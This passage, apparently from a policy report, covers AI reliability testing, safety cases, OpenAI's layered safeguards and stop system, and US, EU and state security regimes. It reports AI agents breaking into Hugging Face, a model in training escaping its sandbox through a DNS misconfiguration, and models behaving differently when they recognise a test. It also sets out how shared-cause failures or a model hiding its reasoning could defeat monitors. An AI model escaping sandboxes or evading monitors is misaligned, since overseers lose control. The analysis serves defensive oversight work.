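After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and only a one in ten chance of another 9,000. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would need to have already seen a billion. This is a third of the earlier figure because even odds require less evidence than 95 per cent confidence. To reach the same odds after much less testing, the observer has to start with a strong belief that the system is reliable, and Littlewood and Strigini asked where such a belief could come from.

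Finding and fixing faults is not enough to show that a system is highly reliable. Testers tend to find the common faults first, so progress slows. In one military-style command and control system, raising the average time between failures from 289 to 1,054 units took almost 12 times as much total testing. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new and worse fault, so testers have to rebuild confidence in the system after each repair.

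A good development process helps, but not enough. Even if a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, the same style of calculation gives only an 11 in 12 chance that the next will succeed. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one alone, though Littlewood and Strigini expected no dramatic improvement.

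They concluded that nobody could validate such extreme reliability in a system that depended on complex software, though the system might still be that reliable. US telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but people knew this only from the operating record of very many switches, and a large outage followed in January 1990.

### When two safeguards fail together

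Engineers who can't make one part reliable enough often add another. This is redundancy, and the arithmetic looks very attractive. Suppose that two safeguards each fail once in 100 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures are common-cause failures, in which a single cause, such as a power cut or a mistake in a shared specification, defeats both safeguards.

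- Both fail from the shared cause: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- Both fail separately: 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00008
- Total: about 0.0011, or roughly once in 1,000

A modest overlap in what causes the two safeguards to fail makes them fail together about ten times as often. A third safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, since the shared cause would still defeat all three once in 1,000 demands. Finding and removing that cause would be better.

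Software companies have tried to avoid shared causes of failure by having separate teams write different versions of the same program. Littlewood and Strigini cited experiments in which this improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Different teams make similar mistakes. Even when they work entirely separately, their versions can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

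### How safety cases respond

If testing can't prove the whole claim, a company can at least write down what it is claiming and why in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions (National Research Council, *Software for Dependable Systems*, 2007).

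A safety case for testing a model inside a company might claim that the model cannot cause a serious cyber attack during the tests. Three smaller claims could support it: the model cannot reach the internet, a monitor would notice if it tried, and staff could stop it before it did much damage. Each needs its own evidence, such as attempted break-outs for the first and timed drills for the last. A reviewer can then challenge a specific claim instead of arguing about whether the model is "safe".

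Safety cases can make a claim modest enough to test, although they do not remove Littlewood and Strigini's limit. Nobody can show by testing that a model will misbehave less than once in a billion hours. But about 3,000 successful trials in a row would support, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that a simple shutdown system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands.

Reviewers also need to know how sure the experts are. Littlewood returned to this problem with Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, who accept that some doubt is inevitable and want safety cases to treat it formally. As an illustration, suppose an engineer is 99 per cent sure that a safeguard fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The remaining 1 per cent could include a safeguard that never works at all. In that worst case,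 the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1.1 per cent:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.011

That is 11 times worse than the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt.

A well-organised argument can still be wrong, especially if its writers look only for supporting evidence. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe.

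### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX went through one of the strictest approval systems in any industry. Boeing had added a program called MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the tail surface to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

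The MCAS software did what its specification required, but Boeing's hazard analysis was wrong. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", well below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Boeing kept that assumption when it later increased the largest movement MCAS could make at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Its simulator tests did not reproduce the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off, so the crews faced a much more confusing emergency than the one Boeing had assessed. DO-178C is a standard for checking a program against its requirements, so it could not have corrected the errors in the requirements themselves.

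The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Delegating makes sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the regulator cannot hire enough people to repeat their work. But those engineers also work for a company with a deadline. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Congressional investigators later found that important FAA staff did not know how powerful MCAS had become, and they called the agency's oversight grossly insufficient.

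### Safety cases and layered safeguards at OpenAI

OpenAI now uses several of these ideas by name. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

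Some of the proposed rules address the bias that undermined the Nimrod case. As 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague must look for weaknesses in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The research, safety and science leaders who review the case can each veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, a prepared plan for pausing every affected run takes effect.

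Under other rules, developers would keep agents' records in storage that nobody can later alter, and a training run would pause automatically if staff did not respond to an alert in time. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model could pass them and still cause harm once in use.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the approach to research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI groups its safeguards into four layers, so that if one fails, others may prevent harm or raise an alarm. During training, when the company is less sure how a model will behave, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can reach. Later it relies more on the model's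 own good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

OpenAI said that its agents' July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face had shown that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the sandboxes. On 20 September, a model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, to get limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

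OpenAI's closest equivalent to an industrial safety function is a system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Whenever a research job requests output from a model, the system checks whether the job still has permission. If the system breaks down, it refuses all requests, just as a well-designed industrial valve closes when it loses power. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that researchers must link every job involving AI agents to an approved safety case, which gives the safety case some practical force.

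The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitor has decided to act. In that time, a 10-gigabit connection could carry about 44 gigabytes, roughly 2 per cent of a 2-terabyte model. Stopping a model's output also does not by itself stop a program the model has already started.

OpenAI's own leaders judge whether a safety case is good enough, with oversight from a board committee. The FAA was a stronger check on the 737 MAX because it could refuse approval. In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to parts of its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine claims that could appear in a safety case, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so.

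Apollo can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence but can't demand changes just because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors may find a hazard that OpenAI overlooked, as an independent engineer might have with MCAS, but finding one doesn't give them the power to stop a release.

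### What carries over to AI models

The SIL bands are a poor fit for the model itself. Every copy has the same weights and therefore the same faults, so a spare copy offers no protection against a bad answer. The failure rate also depends on who is using the model. An error that ordinary users trigger once in a million requests can become routine after someone publishes a prompt that causes it. Conventional software has this problem too, and Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another.

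A language model can encounter an almost unlimited range of environments. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that the company cannot put a model in every situation, so it relies on narrower tests and has to judge how well the results generalise. A model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour, which an aircraft part cannot do. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what it had expected. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the results were useful for comparing models, but a developer could not take a real-world failure rate directly from them.

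AI models can accumulate operating hours faster than aircraft because many more copies can run at once. A million copies would reach three billion hours in 125 days, instead of the 340,000 years that one copy would need. But the developer would get most of those hours only after release, when a failure could already hurt someone, and it would have to notice every failure for the calculation to work. It would also have to leave the model unchanged for those four months. A new version starts with little of its predecessor's record, because further training can change behaviour in areas that nobody meant to touch. In older industries, engineers keep some of that record by changing one part at a time and testing the new part separately, but nobody can yet divide a model's weights into parts in that way.

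Layers of protection are more promising, provided they fail for different reasons. If an agent and its monitor come from the same family of models, text that misleads one may well mislead the other. Monitors that all read the model's written reasoning would fail together if the model stopped writing down its intentions. If half of the failures in the earlier example had a shared cause, two safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands would fail together about once in 200, so adding the second would only halve the failure rate. A developer could reduce the overlap by combining a monitor from another company, a fixed rule that involves no AI, and a person with time to check.

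Industrial standards are most useful for the simple equipment around a model, such as a switch that cuts the network or a system that stops a job. Engineers can list the ways such equipment fails, leave it unchanged while the models are updated, and test it thousands of times. Each drill would have to start with misbehaviour that the monitoring system must detect on its own, because even a perfectly reliable switch is useless if the monitoring system fails to trigger it.

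## Company policies, certification or law: who should set and enforce the standards

Frontier developers still largely judge their own security, and even the SL5 draft would leave some certification to them. Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to change or support this arrangement: a law covering every developer of high-risk models, security conditions for selling to the federal government, an industry-run certification scheme, and voluntary cooperation between companies and government.

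Mitch and colleagues designed a hypothetical law, set of contract conditions and certification scheme in detail, with names and sample penalties. The designs draw on existing US regimes and on 17 interviews from early 2025 with officials, AI company staff and security experts. They don't recommend one option over the others. They think the choice depends on how much harm frontier AI could do and how much of that harm market pressure would prevent.

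### Leaving the rules to companies

A developer's own engineers know where the weights are, who needs them and which safeguards would halt a training run. A regulator would have to hire people with the same knowledge, and Mitch and colleagues accept that the government may not have enough such people to keep its rules up to date. Companies can also move faster. NIST had only an outline of one AI overlay after more than a year of work, whereas a company can change its access rules the day it finds a weakness.

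Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Sharing security details with a regulator is risky because a full description of how a company guards its model weights would be very useful to a thief, and every office that holds a copy is another place it could be stolen from.

Rules burden small companies most. According to Mitch and colleagues, US rules on classified information and defence cybersecurity keep many businesses out of government work, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, partly because they have no security team. For example, a compliance programme that costs $2 million a year would take 20 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $10 million, but 0.01 per cent for one earning $20 billion. Strict rules could also slow developers in one country but not their rivals abroad, such as those in China.

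The argument about small companies is weaker for frontier AI than for defence contracting, because few small companies can afford to train a frontier model and a law can exempt those that do. The argument from self-interest is also incomplete, because customers and investors can't easily see how well a developer protects its weights. A company that spends heavily on security may therefore gain nothing over one that only claims to.

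### Government help without new obligations

The cooperative option leaves companies in charge but gives them what they can't easily get on their own, starting with agreed technical standards. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND recommends for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards. They found no detailed standard for several measures, including decoy systems that expose intruders, automated tests that try to steal the weights, and investor vetting.

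Governments also know more than companies about which foreign agencies are trying to infiltrate AI developers. One industry interviewee complained that officials send too much technical data that companies can find themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend. Mitch and colleagues suggest a single federal contact for AI developers and short declassified intelligence summaries. They also warn that more information can make things worse if a security team has no time to read it.

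Government attack teams could test a developer's defences using secret knowledge of how foreign agencies work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US networks, spent eight months on such a test of a single federal agency, while commercial tests usually last two or three months. But staff cuts in early 2025 left CISA with fewer people for this work, and companies may not want officials looking around their networks.

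For staff vetting, a developer could send the government the names of people about to get sensitive access and receive a pass or fail for each. This would be less intrusive than a full security clearance and could cover foreign nationals. It would mainly catch people with known links to terrorism, serious crime or foreign intelligence, so it would miss an employee who later decides to sell secrets.

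Federal policy has moved in this direction. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a copy of the 2 June 2026 presidential order, commits the government to "working collaboratively with the private sector" on security. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that, under the order, the government asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month may be enough to test what a model can do, but it is much shorter than the eight months CISA spent inside one agency's network.

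Outsiders have trouble judging the arrangement because the government did not publish the framework for these reviews. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The government could publish the general terms of the reviews without revealing the details of a company's defences that have to stay secret.

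### Certification by the industry

Mitch and colleagues call their certification scheme the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO). Committees of AI developers and security experts would run it, and government officials could attend but not vote. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to follow the rules.

A member would register its model, assess its own security and then hire an outside auditor. A committee would read the audit and decide whether to certify the model, and a neutral panel would hear disputes. FASSO would publish the results in a register and check members again after incidents or major changes to a model. A member that failed would get a deadline to fix the problem. If it missed the deadline, FASSO could suspend or withdraw the certificate and publish a summary of the violations.

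The attraction of having AI companies write shared rules is that they would also have to follow them. They know which safeguards stop attacks and which only produce paperwork, and they can update the rules as attacks change. They are also less likely to treat rules as a box-ticking exercise if they helped to write them. Shared rules help even a company that already wants better security, because it can spend the money knowing that its main competitors have agreed to do the same.

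That assurance disappears if a competitor stays out. FASSO would have no power over a developer that never joined, and a member could leave when the rules became expensive. The organisers would therefore face pressure to keep the rules mild. They would also have to publicise their members' failures, which might put other companies off joining. The largest developers might also write rules that suit them and shut out newcomers.

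Developers would have more reason to seek certification if it brought a legal benefit. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could have used a certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not become law that year. Such a defence would also make a lax certifier much more dangerous, because victims could lose their claims as a result of a poor audit.

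### Conditions on federal contracts

A government can also impose standards as a customer. SecureAI, a contract-based regime that Mitch and colleagues propose, would require AI developers to meet security standards before federal agencies could use their models. The White House budget office would issue the policy, and procurement officials would write it into contracts. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, would run the checks. The regime would not need a new law from Congress, so it could start sooner than a compulsory one.

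It would close a gap in the present system. A developer can offer a model to agencies through an approved cloud service without applying the full set of federal controls to the systems on which it builds the model. An agency could therefore run a model that someone tampered with during training, even if the data centre is well protected.

The requirements would depend on what the agency uses the model for. Personnel records would require something between SL1 and SL3, law enforcement data SL4, and secret intelligence SL5. An accredited outside assessor would test the developer's security, and the developer would submit a security plan. If the FedRAMP office approved, the authorisation might last two years, with regular scans and a new assessment after any major change to the model.

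The penalty for failure is the loss of federal business, so its strength depends on how much a company values that business. A developer that earns 1 per cent of its revenue from federal agencies might give up that work. Others would have a reason to improve, and those that found the cost too high could turn down federal work without breaking any law. Mitch and colleagues see this choice as a way to limit the burden on industry, but it also limits how strict the rules can be.

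If the government required SL5 before the SL5 task force's target date of 2028 or 2029, intelligence agencies might have no frontier model to buy, and officials would face pressure to grant exceptions.

### A binding law

The case for a law is that it also covers developers who would refuse to adopt a policy or seek certification. If a stolen model could injure people who have no dealings with its developer, those people can't protect themselves by choosing a more careful supplier. A law also keeps rivals from undercutting careful companies by skipping the same safeguards, and it gives inspectors the right to enter without the company's consent.

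Mitch and colleagues call their version Securing Advanced Frontier Environment—AI (SAFE-AI). Congress would give regulatory powers to an AI Safety and Security Institute, created from an existing office in the Commerce Department. A board of five, whom the president would appoint with the Senate's approval, would oversee its main decisions. A developer's duties would depend on how many arithmetic operations it used to train the model:

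| Tier | Operations used in training | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | More than 10²⁶ | A security plan that covers attacks by states, regular audits, government attack tests and continuous reporting |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | A security plan that covers basic controls, and a yearly audit |
| 3 | Fewer than 10²³ | Registration, basic controls and self-certification |

Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model. It reports that figure, the type of model and the source of the computing power to the institute through a secure website. The institute places it in Tier 1. The developer then studies the weaknesses in its computer systems, buildings, staff procedures and suppliers, and writes a security plan.

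The institute specifies some of the plan's controls in detail, such as who may hold an administrator account. For the rest, it sets a required result, such as preventing state attackers from copying the weights, and the developer explains how it will achieve that result. For example, the developer might propose a weight enclave with a hardware limit on outgoing data. The institute's experts can reject the plan if the limit is too high.

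After approval, inspectors tour the buildings, interview engineers and executives, follow the steps of a training run and compare what they see with the plan. Government hackers may also attack the system. The developer must report any serious break-in within 72 hours and send a summary of smaller incidents every quarter. Employees can report violations to the institute in confidence, which can lead to another inspection.

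Suppose the inspectors find that one engineer can copy a checkpoint alone, although the plan promised two approvals. The institute might give the developer 30 days to fix it and hold monthly meetings to check progress. If the developer fixes it in time, it pays nothing. If not, the sample fines run from $100,000 for poor records to at least $10 million for a critical failure, with perhaps $5 million more for each day it continues. A critical failure that lasted another 30 days would cost:

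$10 million + (30 × $5 million) = $160 million

Mitch and colleagues suggest capping total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 per cent. A company with revenue of $20 billion would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days, and one with revenue of $1 billion would reach its $20 million cap after two days. Further delay would then add no fines, and the institute would have to rely on its other powers, which include naming the company publicly and halting the training or release of its models.

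The tiers would also need frequent revision, because training methods keep improving. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, a developer who needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model today could train an equally capable one in two years with only 2.5 × 10²⁵. The new model would fall into Tier 2, which does not require developers to defend against states. The board could lower the threshold to prevent this, but only if it noticed the change in time.

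SAFE-AI's sample requirement is to stop sophisticated state attackers, but Mitch and colleagues suggest aiming for roughly SL3 and SL4, which would not cover the strongest state operations. SecureAI would be voluntary, but its highest tier requires SL5. Congress would also have to pass SAFE-AI and fund enough skilled inspectors.

### How the options compare

Mitch and colleagues rate each option on three criteria. In the last column, "high" means the option keeps the burden low.

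| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Keeps the burden on industry low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding law (SAFE-AI) | High | High | Low |
| Federal contracts (SecureAI) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification (FASSO) | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements about regimes that nobody has run. Much of the pattern comes from differences in which companies each regime covers. SecureAI rates below SAFE-AI on security because companies can opt out of it, even though its top tier is stricter. The same report elsewhere describes FASSO's burden as moderate, so the gap between some ratings is small. Mitch and colleagues also give a reason to doubt FASSO's low security rating, since experienced engineers might choose cheaper measures that work better than a regulator's list.

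A government could combine the options by offering attack tests now, adding security conditions to its next contracts and using what it learns to write a law. The risk of waiting for the law depends on how well companies protect their models in the meantime.

### Company promises under competition

Anthropic has already withdrawn one of the best-known promises. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how its safeguards will grow with its models' abilities, had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with a weaker one, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

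A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But the same argument favours a binding law, because if every frontier developer had to stop under the same conditions, no company would have to choose between its safeguards and its competitive position.

OpenAI's staff have described a similar pressure. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 29 September 2026) that two employees had emailed executives months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to DT Next, which reprinted the article, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees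 said the company added no new protections.

OpenAI replied that it took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said OpenAI kept improving its security practices but recognised "a need to move faster". He also said the company had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

In November, The Indian Express carried a Reuters report that staff had been raising concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where it tests models. Employees often altered those tools, and the changes were not always checked for weaknesses. OpenAI said it now reviews the tools regularly and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code repositories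 with strict access controls.

Most of these accounts come from unnamed people, and The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. But other evidence also points to security weaknesses at the company. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron used an Anthropic model to break into employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there into some of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's security chief first called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, then apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

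In August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. Supporters of company-set rules can point out that few regulators could bring about a change that quickly. But the company acted after its models had attacked outsiders, and the employees had asked for better monitoring months earlier. Under SAFE-AI, they could have taken the same emails to an inspector.

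In late October, the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and accessed internal discussions of sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord meant to add outside checks without a law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

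Each company promises four layers of protection. It will monitor its models during training and use. An internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. An independent board committee will receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The board committee could have helped at OpenAI, where staff say executives dismissed their warnings. It would give internal checkers and outside auditors someone to report to besides the managers responsible for the release date. But the accord gives ordinary employees no channel to the committee.

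Theft of model weights gets little attention in the AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders. The section on internal controls, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), covers models' abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and whether models hack other systems. A company could fully meet that promise while leaving its weights poorly guarded against spies.

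The accord is also a weak way to enforce standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, though the companies will meet to agree on standards. Two auditors could therefore examine the same safeguards and reach different verdicts, and a company could choose the more lenient auditor. Companies that break the agreement face no fine or loss of licence.

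Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a loophole in the arrangement and asks who audits the AI auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited assessments, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. FASSO would have a committee approve auditors, and SecureAI would use only accredited assessors.

The companies themselves accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Lawmakers who did so would still have to specify what the auditors should measure.

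### What the laws require

California's SB 53 turns some company promises into legal duties. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, though most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

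*California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's text, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, and how it uses outside assessors. It need not meet a minimum level for either, so a company could comply with modest protection and little outside assessment, provided it described them honestly. The law does not require regular audits.

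The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a fine of that size is 0.005 per cent of a year's revenue. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore have required Anthropic to explain why it removed its pause commitment, but not to keep it. The law may even discourage ambitious promises, because a company can be fined only for breaking the ones it makes.

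Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, which leaves a large gap. If a foreign agency copied a frontier model without hurting anyone, the developer would have no duty under that provision to report it. SAFE-AI would require a report within 72 hours of discovering the theft, before the thief had time to do much with the model.

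SB 53 does more to protect whistleblowers. It bars developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks if they tell the authorities about a violation or a serious danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with directors every quarter. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, so employees like the two at OpenAI would at least get a reply. However, the protection covers only certain staff, and the danger must involve a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

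The European Union's AI Act directly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the equipment they run on. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. A company that signs must state which attackers its safeguards are meant to stop, including insiders and criminals, and then put suitable measures in place. It must also generally let qualified outside experts evaluate its riskiest models, but it can proceed without them if it searches and finds none.

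This is close to the outcome-based half of SAFE-AI, with the important difference that the company chooses the attacker. The duties began in August 2025, and from August 2026 the Act allows the European Commission to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's limit for one violation.

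New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

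## Whether security and safety standards have worked in other industries

A standard can fail because companies ignore it, because following it doesn't make them safer, or because it costs so much that a government abandons it. The best evidence is on compliance, since auditors can compare what a company does with what a rule requires. It is much harder to show that compliance reduces theft and accidents, so Mitch and colleagues could not rank the US regimes by how much protection they provide. The audits they cite found wide gaps in compliance.

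### Medical records

The US rules on medical records come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). A hospital, pharmacy or health insurer must carry out a risk analysis of how someone could get at its electronic records, then reduce the risks it finds. In the early years of enforcement, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) relied mainly on these organisations to assess themselves.

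In 2016 and 2017 the department's Office for Civil Rights audited 166 of them. It selected them at random from categories such as hospitals and pharmacies, so the results are a better guide to ordinary compliance than complaint investigations are. Auditors scored each organisation from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (no evidence of a serious attempt). The table uses figures from the office's *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) and counts a score of 1 or 2 as compliance.

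| Duty | Organisations it applied to | Share that complied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell patients about a breach in time | 96 | 76% |
| Post the privacy notice prominently on the website | 100 | 75% |
| Analyse security risks | 63 | 14% |
| Give patients access to their records | 103 | 11% |
| Manage security risks | 63 | 6% |

The organisations did best on two duties that outsiders can easily check, one involving their websites and the other the timing of letters to patients about breaches. Usually only an auditor asks for the risk analysis. Thirteen of the 63 organisations showed no serious attempt at one, and another 21 made what the auditors called negligible efforts, such as copying policies from a trade association's template. A law such as California's SB 53, which relies mainly on published plans, could likewise lead AI developers to do better on duties that outsiders can easily check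 than on the risk analysis itself.

The auditors worked from documents the organisations sent in, so some organisations may have had better security than their paperwork suggested. More than half of the health-care providers in the sample were medical practitioners, many of whom would have had no security staff.

Other organisations may have had worse security than their scores suggested. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024), the auditors checked only eight of 180 requirements. None of the eight covered technical safeguards, such as login controls, or physical safeguards, such as locks.

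The follow-up was also weak. The auditors found serious problems at more than 70 organisations, but the Office for Civil Rights opened only three further reviews, one of them about security. It did not require the others to fix anything, and by June 2024 it had started no new audits, which it blamed on a lack of money. Mitch and colleagues add that the office's investigative staff shrank by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and breaches rose.

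The office replied that its audits were meant to help organisations rather than punish them, and that the law lets them pay a fine instead of agreeing to a correction plan. The HHS Office of Inspector General answered that paying a fine does not end the duty to comply. Both agreed that the office should be able to seek court orders, a power it had asked Congress to grant.

These audits are good evidence that self-assessment left large gaps, but much weaker evidence that outside audits close such gaps, because the office never systematically checked whether the organisations had improved.

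### Defence contractors

The US Defense Department tried to replace self-assessment with outside checks, but has now paused most of them. Its contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a summary by the defence industry association NDIA. The defence secretary then asked for an audit. Inspectors selected 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, but could use the contracts of only nine.

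The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) lists other deficiencies at the nine contractors besides the missing multifactor authentication: weak passwords, known but unfixed flaws, unprotected data on removable drives and poor records of security incidents. Inside Defense reported that the military services and defence agencies had no process for checking whether contractors used the required controls. The Inspector General's record of the audit still lists two recommendations as open.

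Nine companies are too few to show how common these problems were across the industry. But strong passwords are among the easiest controls to implement, and these contractors had promised in their contracts to protect the data.

The department responded by introducing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, which it later simplified. Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified data would have to reach Level 2, which consists of 110 NIST controls, and many would need an outside assessor to confirm this every three years.

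CMMC had far too few assessors. *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026) reported that about 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification, but only 92 organisations could assess them in December 2025. By May 2026 there were 103, according to *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026). Each of the 103 would have had to complete about 260 assessments a year, or roughly one every working day. A consultant told Host that only about 1 per cent of the companies that needed the certificate had it.

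On 13 July 2026 the Department of Defense suspended Phase 2 of CMMC, which would have introduced outside assessments from November, and it formalised the pause in September. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, the department said it did so because compliance costs were forcing innovative companies out of defence work. Contractors must still protect the same data and assess themselves, and the government will carry out selected assessments. The department therefore again relies mainly on self-assessment, which had missed gaps that inspectors found seven years earlier.

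MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which 78 per cent of contractors said they were still working towards certification or already had it. The survey came from Redspin, an assessment firm with a commercial interest in the result, and companies that care about certification were probably more likely to respond. Only 23 per cent of prime contractors, which hire the others, were relaxing the requirement for their suppliers. Large customers can therefore keep a standard in use for a while after the government stops enforcing it.

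### Payment cards, electricity, chemicals and cloud services

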